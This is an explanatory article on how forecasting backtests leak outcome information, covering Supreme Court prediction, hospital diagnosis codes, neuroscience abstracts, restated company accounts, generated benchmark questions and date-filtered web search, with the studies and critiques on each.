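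Katz and colleagues wrote that they used only data available before the decision, but two of their inputs are doubtful. One is the time between the oral argument and the ruling, which helps because the Court's fastest decisions are nearly all unanimous. A forecaster 60 days after the argument knows only that the Court has not ruled yet, whereas the backtest used the fact that the Court ruled on day 60. Stiglitz describes this input as potentially "a kind of leakage". Katz and colleagues saw the objection and answered that in real use the program could count the days so far and update its forecast as they pass, but that count would not include the date of the ruling, as the backtest data did.

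The other doubtful input is the legal issue in each case, which comes from the Supreme Court Database, a catalogue that scholars compile from decided cases. *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database* (Harvey and Woodruff, 2013) found evidence that the choice of issue depends partly on who won and on the known leanings of the justices. The political science site Good Authority gives the example of a dispute over a joint operating agreement between two newspapers, which a coder can file under free speech or antitrust law. A ruling for the newspapers counts as liberal under free speech and conservative under antitrust. A coder who expects a conservative court to rule conservatively may therefore choose antitrust if the newspapers won and free speech if they lost. The program then receives the chosen issue as a fact about the case.

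These leaks can't have added much in recent years, because the program had little advantage over always answering "reverse". Stiglitz ran it again on the 2024 term, once with all its inputs and once with only those known at the time of argument. It predicted 75% of the cases correctly with the later information and 73% without it, a difference of one case out of 56. Always answering "reverse" would also have been right 73% of the time.

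Stiglitz's own system starts from Llama 3.1, Meta's freely available language model. Stiglitz trained it further on material from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument in cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, then had it estimate how likely each justice was to vote for reversal in each case of the 2024 term. A simulation drew the nine votes 10,000 times and counted how often a majority reversed, to turn the vote estimates into a forecast of the ruling. Stiglitz held out the whole term because cases decided in the same year share influences, such as the public mood. By contrast, Kaufman and colleagues, who had reported 74% accuracy in 2019, shuffled their cases at random, so their program could learn about a term from other cases in it.

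The human competitors came from FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the Court's rulings. Josh Blackman, one of Katz's co-authors, launched it in 2009. In *Justice Alito* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he recalls that the best players got up to 85% of cases right.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
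| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 80% |
| Katz and colleagues' program, all inputs | 75% | 68% |
| The same program, only inputs known at argument | 73% | 68% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |

Llama cannot have learned these rulings in training, because Meta released it in July 2024 and the term began in October. But Stiglitz used other language models, which the paper does not name, to extract the features of each case from the filings, including what was legally at stake. If their training data extended past a ruling, their descriptions of the stakes might reflect the result, much as a judge's do. There is no sign that this happened, but using only models released before the term would easily rule it out.

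A bigger problem is the small number of cases. The model's 82% accuracy means it got 46 of 56 cases right, five more than always answering "reverse" and three or four more than the crowd. In a sample this small, chance alone could move the result by about ten percentage points either way. The model was also heavily biased towards predicting reversal. It correctly predicted only seven of the 15 decisions that the Court affirmed, and only one of the six that it affirmed unanimously.

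Oddly, the model beat the crowd on cases but lost to it on votes. Stiglitz attributes the model's success on cases partly to its good calibration, which helps when combining nine uncertain votes into one result. Luck in a few close cases could also explain it. The crowd had an advantage because its members could read commentary and change their forecasts until just before the ruling, while the model had to stop when the oral argument ended.

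The probabilities are better evidence of skill than the count of cases because there are 501 votes to score, although votes in the same case are not independent. The model's Brier score on votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with the 0.35 scored by always predicting reversal with certainty, which is a weak baseline. A forecaster who gave every vote the term's base rate of 65% would score 0.23. On cases, the model scored 0.16, and a forecaster who knew the base rate would score 0.20. The model still does better than these forecasters, but by a smaller margin than in Stiglitz's comparison.

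The as-of date also matters when comparing these results with older ones. Stiglitz trained a version of the model without the oral arguments and found that the arguments added more than ten points of accuracy for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but almost nothing for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Oral arguments are legitimate information for a forecast made after them. But Ruger's experts had to make their predictions before the arguments took place, so their 59% and the later crowd's 76% come from different tasks.

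Forecasting more terms would show whether the 2024 result was luck. Stiglitz has been posting live forecasts for the 2025 term, and Good Judgment Open invited people to compete on some of that term's cases against language models run by The Economist.

### General-purpose language models

Other researchers ask a general-purpose language model how the Court will rule. Stiglitz cites a study by Haim and colleagues in which several such models got 76 to 82% of the 2023 term's cases right, slightly fewer than the human crowd. The Court had published those rulings by the summer of 2024, so they may be in the training data of any model with a later cutoff.

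*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term, which opened on 6 October 2025. All four models were out by then, the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by a week, so their original training data cannot contain the rulings. This rules out the most obvious kind of training leakage but not search leakage, since a model with web access can look up any ruling that has already come out. The drawback is that the developers have since released much stronger models.

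Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices, and Democratic presidents appointed three. If a model correctly identifies the side conservatives favour and predicts a 6–3 vote along these lines, it gets all nine votes right when the Court splits that way. It still gets six votes and the winner right when the Court rules unanimously for that side.

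The four models predicted such splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds. Stiglitz's model shows a similar pattern. It correctly predicted 86% of the votes in cases decided six to three, many of which followed the usual ideological lines, but only 66% in cases decided seven to two.

A model can also predict most of the votes in a case correctly and still get the outcome wrong, as Legalytics, a newsletter about the Court, points out. If the Court splits five to four and the model is wrong about only one justice in the majority, it scores 89% on votes but names the wrong winner. Accuracy on cases avoids this problem, but the petitioner (the side that asked the Court to hear the case) has historically won at least 66% of the time, according to Legalytics. A forecaster's accuracy is therefore evidence of how well it understands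 the disputes only if it does better on cases than always picking the petitioner, and better on votes than guessing from ideology alone.

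## In which other fields are the inputs written after the outcome?

Scientists in many fields have found leaks like the ones in court prediction. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 papers in which researchers looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 papers, which covered 17 fields, reported leakage, and it affected 294 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this number as a lower bound because most of the researchers read only the studies and didn't check the code.

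Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Four come from mixing the training data with the test data: having no separate test set, preparing both sets together, choosing the input variables by looking at both, and leaving copies of the same case in each. Three come from testing on the wrong cases, which may be older than the training cases, related to them (the same patient appears in both sets), or unrepresentative. The eighth type, which includes input leakage, is giving the program an input it should not have. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. They don't subdivide this type, because judging whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the field. The 294 studies include all eight types, so we can't tell from that total how common input leakage is.

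Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed one field themselves. Political scientists try to predict civil wars from facts about a country, such as its GDP, poverty and whether it is a democracy. Several had reported that complex programs, such as random forests, did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 suitable papers that shared all their code and data. Four contained leaks, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex programs.

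Correcting the errors left the complex programs no better than logistic regression in three papers. In the fourth, it cut their lead in *AUC* from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher risk to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaks helped logistic regression too, but the complex programs gained more from them, much as the neural networks in the Strasbourg experiment pulled ahead mainly on text from judgments.

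Only one of the four papers, the one by Kaufman and colleagues, used proxies for the outcome as inputs. The other three filled in missing values incorrectly, for example by filling the gaps in the training and test data together. The civil-war case is therefore good evidence that leakage can create a false advantage, but we can learn little from it about records that people write after the outcome. Hospitals are a better place to look for such records.

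### Diagnosis codes and hospital deaths

Hospitals label each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. Staff can revise the codes during the stay and finalise them only after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well these codes alone could "predict" whether the patient died in hospital. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston, with 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019, about 2% of which ended in death.

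Three standard programs, trained on the earlier admissions and tested on the latest fifth, had AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976, even though they received no vital signs, laboratory results or medications. These AUCs were higher than those of published programs that had used the same database and many more kinds of information.

Among the most useful codes in the logistic regression, cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The other two programs relied heavily on codes for palliative care and "do not resuscitate" orders. A doctor who wants a warning on the first day of a stay has none of these codes, and by the time they are recorded, the warning is mostly useless.

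One program also used a code for superficial injury to the cornea, which is rarely life-threatening. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor complaints when a patient is otherwise stable. If so, the code leaks in the same way as a judge's choice of facts, because both reflect what someone thought worth writing down. But their measure shows only that the code helped the program make predictions, so the code could equally have pointed towards death.

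We can't tell from these scores how large the inflation is. Some of the codes were legitimate information, since a hospital knows from the start that a patient has diabetes or a broken leg. Ramadan and colleagues also had no clean version of the codes for comparison, because MIMIC keeps only the final list for each stay, with no log of when anyone added or changed a code.

American hospitals mark which conditions were present on admission, and some researchers use this mark as a filter. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission*, a study from 2020, called the mark necessary and also argued for excluding codes for palliative care and "do not resuscitate" orders. This removes the most obvious leaks, but Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add the mark after they have assigned the codes. The mark also records whether the patient had a condition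 at admission, while a forecaster needs to know whether the condition was known by then. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain and turns out, after tests, to have appendicitis, which was present on admission although nobody knew it at the time.

The practice is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed the 100 most cited studies that built a prediction model from MIMIC data. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the patient's current hospital stay, and 37 of those used that stay's ICD codes as input. The database's documentation warns against this.

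### Guessing the results of experiments

People write scientific papers, like judgments, after they know the outcome. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test made from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the results in each of 200 abstracts, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but left the background and methods alone. The task was to pick the real abstract from each pair. The researchers counted a language model's choice as the version to which it gave the higher probability, word by word. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts.

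When the models received only the altered sentences, without the rest of the abstract, they did much worse. This rules out the explanation that they succeeded only because the altered sentences read oddly. Luo and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the models combine the results with the background and methods, as a scientist would, but it is equally consistent with the background leaking the result. Authors know what they found when they write their opening sentences, and they choose background that leads up to it. If an abstract begins by saying that little is known about how sleep protects memories, the study probably found that sleep protected some. The people who altered the results left these openings unchanged, so any hint in them favours the real version.

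Luo and colleagues did not test for such hints. They had GPT-4 make 100 more pairs and told it to avoid changes that another sentence would expose, but this instruction only prevents contradictions. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test built from recent biomedical studies, does screen for hints. Its rules flag a question if it contains a threshold that the analysts chose or describes the supposed cause with a word like "deficiency" or "elevated".

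Luo and colleagues checked carefully whether the models had memorised the abstracts. One check compared how far an ordinary compression program could shrink each text with how predictable the text was to the model. If a text is hard to compress but very predictable to the model, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because for models with known training data, articles inside and outside the training set gave much the same results. The check can detect a speech that is widely copied online, but it would probably miss an article that appeared in the training data only once.

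Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have been online before training ended. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and all the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts. Memorisation therefore can't explain the main result. Hints in the background could still explain it, because a model trained on thousands of abstracts can learn how neuroscientists lead up to a finding.

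A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, so the patterns they use can be learned from text read backwards. These could be patterns in how brains work or in how abstracts are written, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Starting from the design

A study's design is a better starting point than its abstract, but who describes the design and when also matters. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave models the set-up of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asked for the result. Models from around the end of 2025 got between 14 and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. These scores aren't comparable with those on BrainBench, where guessing gives 50%, because many of the *SciPredict* questions asked for a number or a written answer.

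The set-ups came from finished papers, and the experts who extracted them knew the results. These experts also collected background knowledge for each question, mostly from earlier studies that the paper cited. Adding it raised the models' accuracy by about three points, while background that the models produced themselves often lowered it. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify what they need to know. That may be true, but knowing the results made it much easier for the experts to pick relevant background, and no forecaster has that advantage.

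Researchers can avoid this problem by using documents from before the experiment. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used the materials that participants in 70 American survey experiments had seen. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and compared the simulated groups to predict 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff, but the model exaggerated the size of the effects.

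*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) comes closest to a clean test with current models. Economists often publicly register a description of a trial, or a full analysis plan, before they have results. Vivalt gave these documents to language models without web access and asked how large each effect would be. A model's forecasts counted only for papers whose results first came out after its training cutoff. Another model wrote the questions from the registrations alone, so the finished papers could not influence the wording.

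The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people, which makes different outcomes comparable.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
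| Always zero | 0.040 |

Astra's error was about 40% lower than the better simple rule's, even though the rule used results that nobody had at the time. Astra typically missed by only 0.053 standard deviations, but this makes it look more accurate than it was, because most of the effects were small. A forecast equal to the average effect in the other papers typically missed by 0.082.

However, researchers can revise a registration, and Vivalt can't rule out that some did so after seeing their results. An audit of the documents found no main results, and the errors were similar after excluding papers whose registrations reported pilot findings or figures such as how many people took up the treatment. The test is also limited to results the economists chose to report, since most of the 14,103 questions that models wrote had no matching result in the eventual paper.

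None of these studies measures how much a description written after the outcome helps prediction. The Strasbourg design would work well for measuring this, because the same model could predict the same trials twice, once from the registration and once from the published paper's introduction and methods.

### Restated accounts

Financial data look safer than prose, since a company's profit for 1998 is a number with a year attached. But companies change old numbers. On 8 November 2001 the American energy company Enron told investors that it would restate its accounts from 1997 onwards and that they should not rely on the earlier versions. It had left several related businesses out of its books. Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), the official filing, gives both sets of figures, in millions of dollars:

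| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income, first reported | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Net income, restated | 9 | 590 | 643 | 847 |
| Debt, first reported | 6,254 | 7,357 | 8,152 | 10,229 |
| Debt, restated | 6,965 | 7,918 | 8,837 | 10,857 |

Enron reduced its reported net income over nearly four years by a total of $586 million, or about 20%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

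Suppose a program is tested on predicting, as of April 2001, which companies will fail within a year. If the database contains Enron's restated figures, the program's inputs show lower profits and higher debts than any investor could have seen at the time. The restated figures still show a profit, so they only hint at Enron's collapse. Paleka and colleagues use Enron as a warning to people who build forecasting tests, although they date the restatement to 2002.

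Their source is *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (Breitschwerdt, 2015), a report from the data company S&P Capital IQ. Breitschwerdt explains that ordinary financial databases file each figure under the period it describes and overwrite it when the company revises it. Most revisions are innocent, and many follow from mergers or new accounting rules. Of more than 5,500 companies, 78% had restated their annual revenue at least once within 400 days.

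Researchers usually try to prevent leakage by using a financial year's figures in a backtest only from two or three months after the year ends. This delay gets the date roughly right, but it doesn't remove later revisions to the figures. Siemens first reported operating income of €7,044 million for its 2012 financial year, corrected this to €6,929 million in the same month, and restated it as €6,372 million a year later. A researcher who ran a backtest in September 2014 with a 75-day delay would have used the restated figure when simulating December 2012.

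Breitschwerdt compared backtests of simple share-picking rules on such delayed data with backtests on "point-in-time" data, which preserve each figure as the company first published it. In Europe, the delayed data overstated returns in 40 of 48 comparisons. For one rule applied to smaller European companies, a difference of 0.09 percentage points a month compounded into a cumulative return 22% too high. But in Japan the delayed data mostly understated returns, and for the largest American companies the differences were usually tiny. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restatements, because a fixed delay can also withhold figures that investors already had, which offsets the leak. S&P Capital IQ also has an interest in the result because it sells point-in-time data.

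### The missing date

Hospitals code diagnoses to get paid, companies correct old accounts because accounting rules require it, and judges write up the facts to justify a ruling. None of these records was made to test forecasts. Their purposes depend on when something happened, so they show which admission or financial year each entry belongs to. The date somebody typed the entry in seldom matters, and MIMIC and ordinary financial databases don't keep it. A scientific paper has a publication date, but a reader can't tell which sentences its authors wrote before they saw the data.

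Without the date of entry, a researcher can only keep or discard whole categories of information. Discarding all the codes from a hospital stay removes the one for brain death, but also the one for diabetes that the doctors had known about for years. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting items by when the hospital's computer system stored them. Point-in-time databases do something similar for company accounts by recording both the period a figure describes and the day it became public. This approach works only if someone saves the earlier versions, because a final list of codes doesn't show which codes a doctor could have seen on the first morning.

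## How can a question about the past give away its own answer?

Questions on public forecasting sites have a reliable date of entry, which hospital codes and company accounts usually lack. Anyone can check that a question was posted in 2021 and that nobody has reworded it since. Such a question can still give away its answer in a 2025 backtest, because the researcher who picked it already knew the outcome.

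### Keeping only settled questions

Paleka and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a test built in 2025 could include the question with the answer "no". The question has the same logical leak as the one about a British recession before 2030, because she would not have turned 100 until April 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" in 2025. A test built in December 2026 could use the question without this leak, because either answer could have been confirmed by then.

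This kind of selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a site has 1,000 questions of the form "Will X happen before 2036?" and that 300 of the events will eventually happen, 50 of them by the end of 2025. If a researcher then builds a backtest from only the questions with answers, it will contain just those 50, and every answer will be "yes", because nobody can record a "no" until 2036.

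| Probability given to every question | Brier score on all 1,000, in 2036 | Brier score on the 50 that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The forecaster who says 30% is perfectly calibrated and does best on the full set, but looks worst in the backtest, where the forecaster who says "yes" to everything looks perfect.

Questions about whether something will last, like the one about the Queen, have the opposite problem, because they can only resolve early as "no". A benchmark with both kinds of question could have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and still give all of them away.

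The leak helps only a system that exploits it. A model that treats each question as if it were asked on the as-of date will answer like the calibrated forecaster, and its score will understate its skill. But a model can exploit the leak without reasoning about the test. If it trains on questions selected in the same way, it can learn that those with distant deadlines tend to resolve "yes".

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two published benchmarks. One came from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They built a system that searches for news and combines several forecasts by language models, and tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting sites. Its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. At least 3.8% of the questions, or about 35, had resolved early and needed no forecasting. One asked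 whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036.

The affected questions are probably too few to matter much. If the leak improved the system's score on them from 0.25 to perfect, its average improved by less than 0.01, while it trailed the crowd by 0.03. Any such help made the system look closer to the crowd than it was, because the crowd forecast while the questions were open and could not use the leak.

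The share was at least 10% in the other benchmark, which Tao, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PROPHET*. They took questions that had resolved in August 2024 from the forecasting site Metaculus and added earlier ones from Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. They wanted recent questions to avoid training leakage, but choosing them by resolution date caused a different leak. One example they give of the task is predicting whether Bitcoin would rise to $100,000 by December 2024. If a question like that had resolved in August, the answer must have been "yes", because a "no" could not be settled until December.

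The choice of as-of dates can also leak the answer. Halawi and colleagues describe a question that opened on 17 April 2023 and asked whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before May. It lifted off on 20 April, which settled the question ten days early. The researchers wanted up to five forecasts per question, each made as of a different date. If they had spread these dates between the opening and the resolution, the last would have fallen just before 20 April. A system that knew the schedule could have inferred that the question ended early, which meant a launch. They therefore spread the dates over the whole period up to the planned closing date and dropped any that fell after the resolution.

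### Writing questions from old news

Forecasting sites don't produce enough good questions for every purpose, so some researchers have language models write new ones from old news. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) created 31,510 questions this way in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, using articles published between 2020 and 2024. For each article, a model wrote two yes/no questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and two multiple-choice questions with four options each.

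One of the questions asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. The question came from a report of the discovery, so the answer is "yes". Nobody would have asked it beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would say "almost certainly not", since bodies seldom turn up on any given block in any given week. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions are too specific in this way, though they admit the estimate is subjective.

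Writing questions afterwards also leaves some questions out. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, people could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But newspapers write little about a company that no longer exists, so a model that generates questions from the news of late 2025 will hardly ever produce that one. Finance researchers call this *survivorship bias*, because the sample contains only companies that survived. A system that never accounts for bankruptcy would score higher on such a sample than it should.

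Dai and colleagues tried to catch bad questions by having a language model score each one on seven criteria. One was that nobody could have answered the question definitively before the article came out. Yet one of their published example questions was how many American states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had known for years. When four people applied the same criterion to 60 questions, their agreement was hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same rating, so they may have disagreed less than this suggests. But the criterion was also one of the two on which the language model agreed least with the human consensus.

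### What a weak model can learn from the wording

To measure how much the questions give away, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021 that could hardly have known anything about the events. They gave it only the text of the questions, training it on earlier ones and testing it on later ones. They balanced the yes/no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. For the other questions, the model saw four options and had to name the letter of the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

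DeBERTa correctly answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions and up to 80% of those with four options. It did much worse on questions that people had written in advance, with 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold. When Paleka and colleagues generated their own four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55% of them right.

A question's wording can hint at its answer, as an example from Dai and colleagues suggests. One of their questions is whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's hush-money trial will be "someone other than" Michael Cohen. Presumably the source article named Cohen, and the generator reversed that fact to produce a question with the answer "no". A model trained on thousands of such questions can learn that this phrasing usually means "no". For the four-option questions, a language model invented the wrong options, and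 Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these may be less likely than the true one.

Some of DeBERTa's success may be legitimate, since a forecaster can fairly infer from a question's wording what kind of event it is about and how common such events are. But this can't explain most of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far stronger model whose training data ran to April 2024, got only 64% of the yes/no questions from 2024 right. The two figures come from different test samples, but DeBERTa, a model from 2021, should not beat it at predicting the news. DeBERTa did better because it had learned patterns in how the generator writes questions.

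The leak may not have raised the scores Dai and colleagues published, because they did not train the models on their questions first. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that any of the flaws they found inflated published results. The risk is greater for systems trained or tuned on such questions.

### Filtering by the answer

Some benchmark builders remove questions they consider unanswerable or too easy. This is harmless if they judge only by what people knew at the time, but some filters use the outcome.

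Tao and colleagues wanted to keep only questions that a forecaster could answer from the news. They collected 100 articles for each question and had a language model estimate how much more likely the *true* answer would be if the reported event had happened than if it had not. Questions score well on this measure when their articles support the true answer, so those with surprising outcomes score badly. If every poll favours one candidate and the other wins, the articles support the wrong answer and the filter may remove the question. The remaining questions then reward a system for believing the news, even though nobody could have known in advance which questions would end in a surprise.

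A newer benchmark, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a filter with the opposite effect. Its backtest uses questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, but leaves out events for which the market already gave the eventual outcome a probability near 100%. Suppose the market gives 100 events a 97% chance each, and 97 of them happen. A strict version of this filter would remove those 97 and keep the three on which the market was wrong. A forecaster could then do well on such questions by betting against any outcome the market rated as nearly certain.

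All 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested did worse than the market. Their filter doesn't undermine this finding, because it removed questions on which the market was almost perfect and no model could have done much better, so the true gap is probably larger. They could avoid the problem by removing every event about which the market was nearly certain, whether it was right or wrong.

### Repairing a backtest

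Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. This rule would exclude all 1,000 questions with the 2036 deadline but allow questions about whether the same events would happen by the end of 2025. It eliminates logical leakage, but it also excludes every question about the more distant future, and researchers already have too few questions.

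Ye and colleagues similarly use only events that opened and closed within their test period. This works if "closed" refers to a deadline that the site set in advance. But if a market closes as soon as the event happens, a question with a 2027 deadline can close in 2026, and the answer is again "yes". There is some evidence that their dates reveal little about the answers. When the models had no access to news, their forecasts did not improve as the closing date approached, although models trained on these questions might learn to use the timing.

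The usual fix for questions made from news is to add near-copies with the opposite answer. This stops a system from succeeding by always saying "yes", but it doesn't make the questions sensible. Suppose the question about Omira Street has a near-copy about the next block, where nobody found a body. An honest forecaster gives each a 1% chance and gets Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.0001, an average of 0.49. Someone who knows that half the answers are "yes" can say 50% to both and get a better score, 0.25. Dai and colleagues' yes/no questions were already meant to be balanced this way, and DeBERTa still found the answers.

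Another approach is to ask for a name instead of a yes or no. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles to train a forecasting model. Although their instructions forbade it, more than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer word for word. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer removed the rest. A model trained on 30,000 cleaned questions got better at forecasting, while one trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse. This may be because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

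But a question can still leak information after the answer is deleted from it. One of their examples asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Their system could read news only up to a month before the resolution. The wording tells it that Ukraine will have a new prime minister by that date, which nobody could be sure of in mid-June.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions still favour events that newspapers report, and that some articles appear long after the event. For their final test, they had a model with web search look for the earliest date each answer was known, and discarded at least a fifth of the questions because that date was too early. They argue that the remaining faults should not affect comparisons between models. This holds only if all the models benefit equally from them, but Paleka and colleagues warn that some systems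 may exploit such faults more than others.

Researchers can check any of these repairs by testing a model that sees only the questions, as Paleka and colleagues did with DeBERTa. This test takes little compute and also exposes a simpler problem. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found that models tend to guess that events won't happen, which is usually right in many question sets but takes no skill. But a low score doesn't prove that the questions don't leak their answers, because a stronger model might find patterns that DeBERTa missed.

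### Asking beforehand

The surest way to keep the answer out of a question is to write the question before the outcome is known. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) did this with language models that search the web, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, their system used news articles and company forecasts to write 14,073 questions that would resolve by the end of December. Of these, 1,499 passed checks for quality and duplicates. Other models looked up the answers in January 2026.

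Only 29.1% of the answers were "yes", about the same as on Metaculus. Some of the questions came from news, but it was published before the events, so the questions did not favour things that had happened. The filters could not favour any answer either, because there were no answers yet. Always answering "no" would be correct on 71% of the questions, but the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134, better than the 0.21 from always forecasting the base rate.

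Automatically generated questions also need reliable answers. An expert checked 100 of them and found two with wrong answers and two that the system should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 96% of their questions were well formed and that the system handled about 95% correctly.

The method is slow because the scores took more than three months to come in, and testing long-range forecasts this way would take years. But once the questions resolve, later researchers can use the whole set as a backtest without question leakage, provided they don't drop any questions based on their outcomes.

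## Why do date filters on web search fail to keep out later information?

A backtest can leak even if all its questions predate the outcomes, because the system may find later information on the web. To prevent this, researchers have mostly relied on date filters, such as Google's "before:" operator, which is meant to return only pages published before a given day. But a filter checks only one date per page, and that date doesn't show when each part of the page was written or why the search engine picked that page over others.

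### The "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write search queries, read the resulting news articles, weigh the reasons for and against an event, and give a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported 87.7% accuracy on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the site's human crowd. They argued that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches them is too. Their technical report was titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

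The comparison was fair only if the bot had no later information than the crowd, so the Center used the search engine's date cutoff. One of the test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. In a comment on the Center's post *AI forecasting bots incoming*, on the discussion site LessWrong, a critic reported trying the obvious Google search with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from 19 April 2024. The critic later found that the bot's code looked for a tag with the date of a page's last update, but doubted that such tags were reliable. In the same thread, the writer Gwern Branwen called Google's search by date "basically completely busted".

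Danny Halawi, whose own forecasting system had been less accurate than the crowd, ran the Center's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. This is strong evidence against the superhuman claim, but it isn't evidence of search leakage, because Halawi also used the Center's retrieval code and any leak in the search would have helped the bot in his test too. Halawi also found signs that GPT-4o's training data ran later than the Center had assumed, which may explain why the bot did worse in his test.

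FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, criticised the Center's report and three similar papers. It declared a conflict of interest, since a simple bot that forecast as well as these papers claimed would make much of its work obsolete. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, it objected that the Center's bot beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts. It also warned that leaks in backtests are "extremely hard to stamp out".

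The Center's researchers stood by the result and said they had screened for leaks more carefully than the critics assumed. They also defended the word "superhuman", which their announcement used to mean roughly as accurate as a crowd, not better in every respect. Metaculus invited them to enter the bot in its live tournament, where they would not have needed a date filter.

### How often the filters leak

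The critics had shown through a few examples that a date filter can leak, but not how often it happens. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They note that most backtests of this kind, including Halawi's, relied on search filters or on the publication dates that pages report.

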